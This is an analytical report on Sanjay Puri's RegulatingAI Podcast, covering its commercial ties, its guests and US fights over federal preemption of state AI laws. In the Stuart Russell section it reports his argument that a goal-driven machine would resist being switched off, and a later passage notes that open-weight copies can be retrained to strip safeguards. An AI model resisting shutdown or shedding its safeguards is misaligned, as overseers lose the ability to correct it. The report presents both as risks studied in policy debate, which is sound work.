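# Sanjay Puri's RegulatingAI Podcast and its interviews with lawmakers on AI rules

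## Who makes the podcast and what the host argues

The RegulatingAI Podcast is an American interview series about the law and politics of artificial intelligence. Its host is Sanjay Puri, a technology entrepreneur in Washington, D.C. He usually interviews one guest for about half an hour. Guests have included members of Congress and of the European Parliament, state officials, former heads of government, professors, campaigners and company executives. The podcast's publisher, RegulatingAI, also holds policy events and is an initiative of Knowledge Networks, a Virginia nonprofit that Puri founded and chairs.

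Puri's *RegulatingAI Podcast* began in 2023. By mid-May 2026, the directory Play Podcasts listed 171 episodes, roughly 100 hours of audio, with a median length of 35 minutes. Puri released 68 of them in 2023 and 2024 combined, 77 in 2025, and 26 in 2026. New episodes came out especially often in the spring of 2025. Podcast Addict listed 93 on 12 March, when the show was called *Regulating AI*, and Podstatus listed 119 on 11 June, a rate of two a week.

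The podcast officially releases one new episode a week, but episodes often come out in batches, such as the three released on 7 April 2026. The episode total is slightly too high because a 19-minute conversation with the journalist Raju Narisetti appears in both February and April 2026, under nearly the same title.

### Puri and his organisations

Puri came to AI policy from business and Indian American politics. Sanjay Puri's *Media Kit* gives his title as chief executive of Autonebula, an incubator for companies that apply AI to transport. He also founded and chairs the US-India Political Action Committee (USINPAC). In the US, political action committees collect donations and pass them on to candidates. He says he has facilitated more than $300 million in deals between the US and India through a trade group, the Alliance for United States India Business. He has also testified in Congress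 on US-India relations. He hosts two other podcasts, *Indianness* and *Chief AI Officer*.

In the show's description, Puri presents himself as an expert in AI regulation, but the career he lists is more that of a businessman and convener who knows Congress well. That background probably explains the guest list better than any technical expertise would.

Knowledge Networks is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. RegulatingAI's work for lawmakers is mostly briefings, papers and events. At a Capitol Hill briefing on 29 March 2024, speakers from the United States, the EU, India and Africa addressed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and committee staff, according to The American Bazaar's *RegulatingAI, founded by Indian American Sanjay Puri, hosts congressional briefing*. Puri aims at staff because no legislator can become an expert in everything and aides draft much of the law,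 which is a sensible enough reason.

The second annual RegulatingAI Policy Summit, held in Las Vegas in August 2025, had a more commercial setting. Soumoshree Mukherjee, who regularly covers the podcast for The American Bazaar, reported that Congressman Rob Bresnahan gave a keynote and that a summit for chief AI officers ran in parallel. At the event, Puri described a growing synergy with Ai4, a business conference that drew more than 8,000 people.

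It is unclear who pays for all this. Neither Puri's media kit nor RegulatingAI's press releases name a donor, but Knowledge Networks, a nonprofit, markets services to companies that AI rules affect. The clearest example is Policyora, a subscription-style tool that tracks AI regulation in more than 50 jurisdictions. Knowledge Networks' page *The World's Premier AI Policy Intelligence Platform* markets the tool to Fortune 500 companies, law firms, consultancies and governments, and promises to fit it into their compliance work. It also advertises a speakers' bureau, a network for AI executives and a set of awards for corporate AI compliance.

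Knowledge Networks planned to launch a second product, a certificate in responsible AI leadership for senior executives, in the second quarter of 2026. Its prospectus, *The World's Premier Responsible AI Leadership Certification*, includes projected revenue for year five. It also lists RegulatingAI's subscribers among the headline numbers, so the audience for the policy work is part of the sales pitch.

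Knowledge Networks has a commercial interest in new AI laws because they create demand for people who can explain them, and some of Puri's guests work for the sort of large company it wants as a customer. The policy Puri says he favors partly conflicts with this interest, since a single worldwide set of rules would leave much less for Policyora to track. It is not improper for a charity to charge for services, and it is hard to tell how much business exists. The Policyora page mentions a Fortune 500 client base, but Policyora is still recruiting founding members for its advisory board.

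### The case for regulation

Puri set out his views most fully in an interview with The American Bazaar, published on 1 November 2024. He noted that the Food and Drug Administration requires cancer drugs to pass clinical trials before they can be sold, and that the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft safety. He argued that AI will matter at least as much to health, education and national security, so it needs safeguards too. He said the purpose of these safeguards is "not to stop innovation, but to provide a consistent set of rules" for developers.

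Puri's comparison with drug regulation implies stricter rules than he proposes. Drug makers must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. An equivalent rule for AI would require a licence or approval before release, and Puri asks for neither. When the interviewer asked what success would look like, he named getting deepfakes, discrimination and bias in hiring onto the legislative agenda. One can defend these goals without mentioning the FDA. The comparison does show that people accept safety rules for technologies they value, but it doesn't establish which rules AI should have.

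Puri expected Congress to pass small laws on particular harms instead of one comprehensive act, because the political climate was polarised and members had, he said, introduced more than 100 AI bills without passing any. He contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

Two of Puri's worries concern power. The first is that a few companies will come to dominate AI as they did social media. He gives this as a reason for the podcast, saying he wanted a discussion that included more than chief executives with a vested interest. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Large firms have asked for regulation, he noted, and some small firms suspect that they want it as a barrier to competitors. His answer is to write rules that a small company can afford to follow, but he did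 not say how. This is hard because an exemption for small developers lowers their costs but may also exempt a dangerous product.

The other worry is that AI systems trained mostly on English-language data may handle other cultures' histories and customs badly, and that languages with little text online could decline. Puri pointed to countries that are building their own language models in response.

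Puri also wants a common global framework, because companies that face different rules in every country will innovate less. He had already told the Capitol Hill briefing in March 2024 that AI "knows no boundaries". This is in slight tension with his concern for local cultures, but the two are compatible if the common rules set only a minimum and leave the rest to each country. Puri has since moved towards something like that. At a United Nations summit in Doha in November 2025, he named five pillars for AI policy: localised strategies, risk-based regulation, strong data governance, public participation and international cooperation (Knowledge Networks, 2025). The list includes both aims but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

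By June 2026 Puri had summed up his position in a slogan, telling a panel of former leaders that the choice is between "governed innovation and ungoverned risk". Hardly anyone would choose ungoverned risk, and the actual disputes are over how much to govern AI and who should do it. An opponent of new AI statutes could accept the slogan by arguing that existing law already governs AI.

### Where the case comes under strain

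In January 2025, five days after Donald Trump's inauguration, RegulatingAI applauded Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Less than three months earlier, Puri had warned against leaving AI to a few big companies, and Stargate gives three companies control of an enormous amount of computing power. He tried to reconcile the two positions in RegulatingAI (2025), saying that his organisation would work with the administration and industry so that start-ups could also get the heavy computing power they lack.

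That is a reasonable hope, but the statement cites no term of the project that would give small firms access, and it sets no condition on the praise. It also doesn't discuss energy, although Puri had told The American Bazaar that AI's heavy electricity use was a reason to use smaller models where they would do. A plausible explanation is that RegulatingAI depends on access to lawmakers of both parties, so it had good reason to praise a new president's flagship project. If so, the statement is weak evidence of what Puri thinks about concentration, and somewhat better evidence of how willing RegulatingAI is to criticise people it needs.

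"We're not lobbying," Puri said in the 2024 interview, explaining that the aim was to educate decision-makers. This may be true in the narrow legal sense, because US tax law treats a charity's work as lobbying mainly when it presses for or against particular legislation, which a general briefing on AI does not do. But "education with a point of view" would be a more exact description. RegulatingAI called itself a platform for "grassroots advocacy" in its partner profile for the Ai4 conference, it has employed a government affairs manager, and Puri has preferences about what Congress should do.

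Puri, who interviews members of Congress about AI, also chairs USINPAC, a committee whose legal purpose is to help finance campaigns. This does not contradict the claim, because USINPAC is a separate organisation with a different subject, but listeners might want to know about it when they hear a friendly interview with a politician.

One of Puri's business interests bears more directly on the podcast's subject. Autonebula has worked with around 25 companies, many of them in autonomous transport. Asked about self-driving vehicles, Puri said the difficulty was the patchwork of rules across states and countries, not the technology, and he called for consistent regulation. He may well be right that a lorry should not face different rules in every state. But consistent rules would also help the companies he backs, and the patchwork complaint is a main argument for federal preemption, in which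 a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

### Audience, awards and press coverage

The podcast's audience is probably small, at least for the audio version. On his own website's page for the show, *Regulating AI*, Puri reported 9,900 listeners and 26,400 downloads for 41 episodes, or about 640 downloads an episode. A few well-known guests may account for many of those downloads, and a download does not prove that anyone listened. These figures are also old, since the series had passed 41 episodes before the end of 2024.

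Later numbers are harder to interpret. Knowledge Networks says RegulatingAI has more than 100,000 subscribers, about ten times the number of listeners given on Puri's page, but doesn't explain what they subscribe to. Newsletter or social media subscribers could explain the gap. The app Castbox showed 14 subscribers and 124 plays for Puri's *RegulatingAI Podcast* when it listed 147 episodes, an average of less than one play per episode, but that count excludes YouTube, Apple and other apps. The total may not matter much for a series about legislation, because even a few dozen congressional aides would be a valuable audience, but no published figure shows whether they listen.

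The boldest claims about the podcast's reach come from its publisher, Regulating AI. In its entry for the ninth Shorty Impact Awards, a competition for socially minded digital work, it reported more than 29,000 downloads, a 300% rise in listening over a year, guests from 20 countries, and invitations to give congressional briefings as a result of the podcast. It also said that policy proposals from the show had "gained traction" in international forums, but named none of them. The entry page shows no prize, but The American Bazaar reported that the podcast won a Silver Honoree placing in News and Politics at the 17th annual Shorty Awards, the sister competition. That placing recognizes social media and digital work and does not certify the accuracy or independence of the interviews.

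On independence, the entry mentions editorial guidelines and an advisory board of "leading AI ethicists, policymakers, and technologists" that helps choose guests. Regulating AI (2024) announced a board of eight former politicians that June, including Cory Gardner, a former US senator; Jorge Quiroga, a former president of Bolivia; and Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland. The American Bazaar later reported that Mehdi Jomaa, a former prime minister of Tunisia, had joined. Such a board can help the podcast reach officials in many countries, but it is less clear that it could catch a technical error. Board members have also appeared as speakers. Daniel Donovan, a former congressman, joined Puri for a roundtable at the 2025 summit, and Aho sat on the June 2026 panel.

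The same award entry lists AP News, NBC, CBS, Fox and ABC among the outlets that have featured the podcast. Much of the podcast's visible coverage is its own publicity. At least five announcements between June 2024 and June 2026 went out through EIN Presswire, a service that organisations pay to distribute their press releases to other websites. The Doha release appeared in the press release section of a local Fox station's site, which suggests how a network's name might get onto such a list. The Stargate statement ran in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* with a sentence that breaks off after "We hope that Stargate". A blog reprinted RegulatingAI's *Congresswoman Sarah McBride Joins Sanjay Puri to Talk Federal Regulation* (2025), which is about an ordinary episode. RegulatingAI's *RegualtingAI’s Sanjay Puri and Club de Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026), about the June panel, still had the misspelling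 in its headline and two different names for its keynote speaker when a news site republished it, so evidently no editor had looked at it.

There is little coverage from outside this circuit. Digital Watch's *Experts join Regulating AI's new advisory board* is a short item that closely follows the 2024 release. The American Bazaar is the only outlet that covers the podcast repeatedly, and it mostly relays what guests said. For example, Mukherjee's *AI governance, copyright, global collaboration* (2026) summarises a discussion in a few approving paragraphs, under an editor's note that the views are the speakers' own. Such articles are useful for their quotations but contain no scrutiny of what the speakers said.

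### Who appears

Legislators give the series its standing, but they are a minority of its guests. A fair sample comes from three sets of episode listings: 20 entries from 2024 on Puri's website, 19 on Castbox from the second half of 2025 and the turn of the year, and the 20 that Play Podcasts listed from February to May 2026. Nine of these 59 entries, about 15%, feature someone whom the publisher identifies as a sitting legislator. Five are members of the US Congress, two are US state legislators, and two are members of the European Parliament.

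The mix of guests has changed over time. In the 2024 stretch, professors and academic physicians were the largest group, with eight of the 20 entries. Legislators had four, as did people from companies, including Meta and PwC. The Castbox stretch has more executive officeholders, including a governor, a state attorney general and a finance minister. In the 2026 stretch, only one title names a sitting legislator, the Portuguese MEP André Franqueira Rodrigues. Seven of those 20 entries come from conferences, six from the AI Impact Summit in India and one from Davos. These seven run 14 to 20 minutes each, about half the usual length.

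## The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Puri's first guest, in October 2023, was Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. Regulating AI's *Navigating the Challenges of AI Legislation* lists their topics, which included a possible AI agency, regulatory capture, the open-sourcing of large language models, deepfakes in elections and how soon Congress might act. Puri raised much the same topics with many later guests, which makes the early interviews easier to compare. The comparison is limited, though, because most of what RegulatingAI has published about them consists of show notes, timestamped summaries that usually give the subject of an answer but not the answer itself.

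### What Washington was deciding

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its most contested part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. This part required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order also required agencies to write guidance on watermarking and discrimination, and to pilot a shared computing resource for researchers. It did not require anyone to seek approval before releasing a model. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

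The CREATE AI Act would have written that shared resource, the National AI Research Resource, into law. The resource would have given university researchers and others outside the big companies computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. The House science committee advanced the bill on 11 September 2024, according to AIP's *Anna Eshoo*, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. It should have been one of the easier AI bills to pass, since it had sponsors in both parties and restricted nobody.

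Senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, released the third document, a policy roadmap, on 15 May 2024. They had held nine forums with outside experts, according to Orrick's *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy* (2024). The roadmap was 31 pages long, and Brookings reported that it proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research and development by 2026.

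At an event that Axios (2024) held in February, Rounds described the roadmap, which was never a bill, as a set of ideas for committees and said the group was "not so much telling everybody what to do". He expected to publish it in March, but it came out in May. That left committees less than eight months to turn it into law before the Congress ended, and no general AI law resulted.

### Eshoo and Obernolte

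Anna Eshoo was co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus and Jay Obernolte was its vice-chair; both are from California. Puri released their interviews within four consecutive episodes, so the politics had barely changed between them. The table lists the topics in two Regulating AI episodes, *Balancing AI Risks and Promises with Congresswoman Anna Eshoo* and *Exploring the Future of AI Regulation With a Congressional Insight*, with the minute and second at which each topic begins.

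| Topic | Eshoo (Democrat) | Obernolte (Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1:23, the research resource in the order | 2:06, the order and regulatory overreach |
| CREATE AI Act | 5:31, access for diverse sectors | 4:54, access across academia |
| Open-weight models | 10:43, security implications | 14:25, implications |
| False content | 12:18, deepfakes in elections | 16:08, misinformation and transparency |
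| Level of government | 8:03, the role of state laws | 19:44, federal over regional or global rules |
| Corporate power | 18:15, avoiding monopolies | 6:41, regulatory capture |
| When Congress will act | 20:38 | 21:42 |
| In one interview only | 3:20, durable statutes; 14:29, retraining and foreign talent | 8:57, bias in hiring; 11:05, a new regulatory structure; 18:19, diverse perspectives |

Puri introduced the executive order differently to each of them. He began with a policy that Eshoo had already written into her own bill, but with Obernolte he began with overreach. Their statements elsewhere at the time show that they were closer than this suggests. In January 2024 Obernolte said in the Washington AI Network's *House AI Caucus Vice Chair Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Kevin Mullin* (2024) that making companies report on their AI was not necessarily a bad idea. He objected that the president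 lacked the constitutional authority to require it and would probably lose in court. That argument would still allow Congress to impose the same requirement.

Eshoo also wanted a statute, but her reason was that "an executive order can be done away with by future administrations", as she told Axios (2023). Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI thirteen months later.

Eshoo and Obernolte differed more on the role of the states. In the same interview, Eshoo said she could not vote for a federal privacy bill that would have overridden California's law, because she wanted federal law to be a floor and not a ceiling. She was speaking about privacy, but the principle applies easily to AI. Obernolte discussed the case for federal rules, which is closer to Puri's own preference.

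Puri asked Obernolte about regulatory capture and Eshoo about monopoly. The two worries are related, but fear of capture is a reason to distrust new rules, while fear of monopoly can be a reason to want them. Eshoo would have been at least as good a person to ask about capture, because she had brought in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark to brief lawmakers. She told TIME, "We need to bring people in to educate us." That is a fair point, since few members know the technology, but such briefings also give companies an early chance to frame the problem. Obernolte, who has written software for much of his life, depends less on them.

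Puri asked both of them when Congress would pass AI legislation. The show notes include the question but not their forecasts, so readers can't use the notes to check the predictions. Obernolte made a related forecast publicly. He thought the House could pass more than a dozen AI bills in 2024, according to POLITICO's *Obernolte*. Passing separate bills in one chamber is much easier than enacting a comprehensive law. He also co-chaired a House task force that published an agenda for Congress in December 2024, according to CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*.

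In August 2023, before the podcast existed, Young made the most accurate forecast of any of these guests. He said he did not expect sweeping AI legislation, according to Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). He thought existing laws "merely need to be applied to current and to future circumstances" by agencies with enough staff.

He has been right so far about the sweeping law. Congress passed a narrow one, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Congressman Joseph Morelle had discussed an earlier bill on that harm with Puri, as the notes to Regulating AI's *Advocating for Stronger AI Regulations To Safeguard Civil Liberties* show. But a general federal framework was still a proposal in 2026. Lawyers discussed the uncertainty ahead of it that April on Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework*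 (2026), and Obernolte explained a "proposed federal framework" on a podcast from the UCR School of Public Policy (2026).

### Three senators and Vermont

The Senate interviews dealt more with competition and security than with restrictions on companies. According to Regulating AI's notes, Puri and Rounds discussed intellectual property, weapons, faster drug approvals, biological threats and the role of community colleges in retraining workers. These topics mostly concern what the government could do with AI, or do for people affected by it. Rounds's general view of AI helps to explain the focus on its uses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2024 briefing for South Dakota legislators, Rounds (2024) called AI "simply another tool created by humans".

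Young's interview came closer to regulation. Regulating AI's *Breaking Down the Senate AI Policy Roadmap with Senator Todd Young* lists as topics how existing laws adapt to AI, government expertise, the $32 billion, China, semiconductors and global standards. The first two match his 2023 position exactly. Semiconductors are also his subject, since he drafted the CHIPS and Science Act with Schumer, as Schneider notes in *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*. In a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Young had called the roadmap the "most comprehensive and impactful bipartisan recommendations" on AI ever to come from Congress, which may be true, though Congress had produced few such recommendations.

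Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, had a bill that would require watermarks on AI-generated material, and it is the opening topic of Regulating AI's *Balancing AI Advancements With Public Safety and Transparency with Senator Pete Ricketts*. The episode directly followed Obernolte's. Obernolte thought such watermarks would mislead people, because "everyone will follow the law except for the malicious actors", and preferred to mark authentic content.

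Obernolte's objection is a good one, since viewers who get used to watermarks may trust a fake that has none. But under his alternative, people might dismiss a genuine video because the phone that filmed it added no mark. Watermarks on AI output would still help against the many people who share fakes carelessly, though this is a smaller benefit than supporters usually have in mind. The two Republicans did agree on preemption, which Ricketts also discussed.

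Puri's interview with two Vermont Democrats, Attorney General Charity Clark and state representative Monique Priestley, lasted more than 50 minutes and was about ordinary commercial data. *Protecting Consumer Rights in the Age of AI*, Regulating AI's summary of the interview, covers "free" apps that people get in exchange for personal information, children's privacy, pressure from lobbyists, discrimination, deepfakes and AI products that companies release too early. It also mentions data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

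Such a rule affects AI directly, because a company cannot train a model on records it never collected. A state can also enforce it without deciding what counts as AI or which models are dangerous, which is a practical advantage over most of the federal proposals. The rule does much less about models trained on public web pages or harm unrelated to personal data.

### Advanced AI, start-ups and civil liberties

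Catastrophic risk was a minor subject in the early series. Of the 20 episode summaries from 2024 on Puri's website, only the one for S. Alex Yang of London Business School mentions existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. According to Regulating AI, two other guests spoke about related subjects: the biologist Paul Rainey discussed self-replicating AI systems, and the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov discussed safeguarding humanity. Even counting all three episodes, the subject came up less often than health or medicine, which five of the 20 summaries cover, though the summaries may leave out brief discussions of risk.

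Two episodes outside that sample discussed it at greater length. *Existential Risk in AI with Otto Barten* was entirely about the danger from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The other was with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

Regulating AI's *Delving Into AI Ethics, Safety and Global Regulations with Stuart Russell* begins with the limitations of the executive order (2:22), followed by the EU AI Act. After a minute on open source, Puri and Russell spent more than four and a half minutes on how to control systems more powerful than humans (8:31). Russell had argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a capable machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. He proposed machines that are uncertain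 about what people want and therefore let people correct them. Critics doubt that anyone can build lasting uncertainty of this kind into a real system, but his argument about the danger does not depend on the remedy working.

The next topic was safety measures during development (13:08). Russell has long wanted developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Biden's order was much weaker, because a company that reported bad test results could still go ahead. Puri likes the comparison to drug approval, and Russell's position is closer to it than anything Puri himself has proposed.

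They then turned to AI agents (15:12), programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents are harder to control because they can do damage before anyone has read their output. They later discussed a dedicated AI regulator (21:49), followed by international cooperation on safety.

Other technical and policy guests emphasized different dangers. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed whether to regulate the technology or its uses, and how companies should prevent misuse. Regulating AI's *Balancing Innovation and Regulation in AI with Zico Kolter* also lists human involvement in AI decisions as essential. That safeguard works only where a person can understand a decision in time and overrule it, and Russell doubts that people can do this with very capable systems. Kolter's approach is more useful for a loan application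 or a medical scan.

Daniel Colson runs the AI Policy Institute, which studies the governance of the most powerful AI systems. His interview, Regulating AI's *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson*, separates risks in the technology from risks in its applications, then discusses the abuse of open models and ends with AI's challenge to humans as the "dominant thinkers". Yang linked open models to international cooperation in Regulating AI's *The Future of Open-Source AI and Its Global Implications*. Open-weight models are hard to regulate because a developer cannot recall the weights after release, and anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

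Free model weights give start-ups a cheap way into the market. Nathan Lindfors spoke for start-ups as policy director of Engine, an advocacy group. The topics in Regulating AI's *Advocacy for Startups in AI Policy with Nathan Lindfors of Engine* include regulatory capture, open models, bad actors and liability. *Startups and AI policy*, by Jung and Lindfors, stresses that the field includes companies of all sizes. A rule written for OpenAI could therefore ruin a firm of ten people. This is a strong argument for exempting small firms from paperwork, but not from safety rules for powerful models. A company that warns against regulatory capture may simply want fewer rules, and an industry can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak.

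Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, were more concerned with people AI already affects. *Balancing AI Innovation and Civil Liberties with Esha Bhandari of ACLU* covers civil rights in the executive order, policing, bias, and whether developers, deployers or users should be liable for harm. Patel's interview, released on 17 December 2024 as episode 56, covers immigration decisions, surveillance and facial recognition. The government is often the user in these cases, so rules for AI companies would not address much of the problem.

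Patel nevertheless discussed a remedy that Russell had also discussed, a dedicated regulator. Regulating AI's *The Fight for Fairness and Transparency in AI Systems with Faiza Patel* lists the need for one, especially in national security. The regulator would need engineers who can test a model before release to address Russell's concern, and the power to inspect intelligence and police agencies to address Patel's. One office could in principle do both, but it would struggle to restrain the security services if it relied on them for expertise.

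## American lawmakers and state officials since 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI mainly as a race the United States must win. Biden had asked developers for reports and test results, but Trump's plan concentrates on making it easier to build data centres and other infrastructure, a shift that Silicon Valley applauded, as Zeff noted in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. The plan also advises federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI funding. Since then, much of the discussion with Puri's American guests has been about who may write the rules, and several of them hold or have held offices whose powers are at stake.

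### The attempts to block state laws

Federal preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law. Federal law means statutes, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorised an agency to write. It does not include a president's instructions to his own departments, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. So a president who wants to get rid of a state law has to sue the state, put conditions on its grants or persuade Congress to act. Trump's administration has tried all three, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws.

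| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the House budget bill | Dead: the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Dead |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Stands, but cancels no state law by itself |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | Not enacted |
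| 4 June 2026 | Draft House bill with a three-year freeze | Not enacted |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Still a proposal |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a narrower House bill | Pending, with a rewrite under way |

The ten-year ban failed because members of both parties and Republican governors objected to it, citing child safety and states' rights. Tech Policy Press' *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (2025) notes that the ban's removal from the budget law left states free to pass more legislation. When supporters tried again through the defence bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose them, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

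Carusone and Carusone's *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* describes the core dispute as being about who should regulate AI, since even the industry agrees that somebody should. That is a little too generous to the 2025 proposal, which would have blocked state rules for a decade without replacing them with federal ones. In practice, it would also have determined whether anyone regulated AI.

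Trump's order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump said at the signing that AI companies need a central source of approval, as Hendrix reported in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). Hendrix's guest, the law professor Olivier Sylvain, expected the order to fail in court.

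Colorado was the first target. In 2024 the state had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Under the new version, which takes effect in January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, and must explain an adverse decision within 30 days. Industry had been attacking the old law for two years and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the change.

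The Federal Trade Commission's proposal rests on the more ambitious theory that federal law already preempts a law like Colorado's by implication, wherever the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC probably has the stronger argument, because Congress has never enacted a regulatory scheme for AI that Colorado's law could conflict with.

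In Congress, the central figure is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former guest of Puri's. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026 that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

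Their FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Anna Eshoo had taken the same position on privacy years earlier. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so this version has better prospects than the June draft did, though courts could spend years deciding which state laws count as more protective.

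### Members of Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-led the House AI task force with Obernolte. His main point to Puri was that nobody really knows how large language models work, and that they sometimes produce fluent but false answers. He concluded that the models should never make certain decisions alone. *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes his 2023 bill to keep a human in control of any nuclear launch.

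This is a very easy case for legislation, since hardly anyone wants the alternative. The harder problem is a human who formally makes the decision but has only a few minutes and relies on an AI system's warning. Lieu's standard for medicine is also too strict. He said an AI that fills prescriptions must be "a thousand percent correct every time", which no pharmacist is. A system that made half as many mistakes as people do would save lives but fail his test.

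Lieu wanted existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to write rules for their own fields. According to Mukherjee, he also regretted the repeal of Biden's order, which he called a bipartisan effort supported by industry and academia. Calling it bipartisan is an exaggeration, given that Obernolte had thought its reporting rule unconstitutional.

Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also wanted different rules for education, health care and finance, but his reasons had more to do with national strategy. He told Puri that the United States would beat China by "running faster", not by playing "keep away", and he blamed EU regulation for turning Europe into a "desert of innovation", The American Bazaar reported. Lieu was more supportive of restricting exports of advanced chips, but he too thought the advantage would be temporary.

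Industry-specific rules are attractive because a bank regulator, for example, already knows what a bad loan decision looks like. But a general chatbot may help with homework, tax and suicidal thoughts on the same evening, and no single agency is responsible for it. Such rules also would not easily cover dangerous abilities that a model has before any industry uses them. Neither congressman addressed these gaps in his published remarks.

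Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked for a "Goldilocks solution", with rules strong enough to protect people and light enough to keep American companies competitive. More specifically, she wanted Congress to lead because differing state laws hurt small businesses, but she wanted Delaware to be free to act when federal action falls short, RegulatingAI reported. She favoured full funding for the National Science Foundation and for NIST, the federal standards institute, and government spending to help small firms pay for AI. She viewed Europe more favourably than Auchincloss did, and thought the United States could copy what worked there and drop the rest.

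McBride and Lieu differed most on jobs. Lieu compared AI to the word processor, which reduced the number of secretaries while creating other work. He noted that past technologies had ended up adding jobs overall, but admitted it was hard to know what would happen this time. McBride was more worried about white-collar workers and rising inequality, and raised the possibility of a universal basic income and of benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. The historical record supports Lieu on the long-run total, but there is much less evidence in it about how fast people can move from old jobs to new ones, which is mostly what McBride's proposals address.

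Obernolte returned to the podcast on 2 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed his order and five months before Obernolte published the draft that tried to turn preemption into law. The episode, recorded at an event of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, lasts only 12 minutes, though its timing should have made it one of the most important interviews of the period. Audible lists its topics as the future of AI regulation, the balance between innovation and responsibility, and ASEAN's role, with no mention of state laws.

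Puri's guests from both parties want to protect children, worry about deepfakes, and fear falling behind China. Each party is divided over preemption. Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* describes a split between Silicon Valley Republicans and Trump's populist supporters, and McBride is more willing than many Democrats to let Congress take the lead. The Republican split also appears among Puri's guests from the states.

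### The case for state power

Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, wrote the state's best-known AI bills. His episode, *Trump's AI Executive Order vs California*, came out on 27 November 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, so Wiener must have been responding to an earlier draft. CSIS's *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws While Meta Showcases Risks* compares that draft with the final order. Wiener kept to his position in February 2026, when he called the signed order outrageous and said California's law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

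Wiener's first AI bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for catastrophic failures. The industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is little for such companies, and a published framework may still be weak. The employee protections may prove the most valuable part, since they can bring out facts that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

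Wiener told Puri that a single set of federal rules would be best in a perfect world, Mukherjee reported. But he objected that Congress might override the states and then pass something weak, fail to enforce it, or reverse it after the next election. He pointed to Congress's record on technology, including the lack of a federal privacy law. He also said there were no deepfake rules, which was wrong because the Take It Down Act had passed that May, but one narrow law barely weakens his argument.

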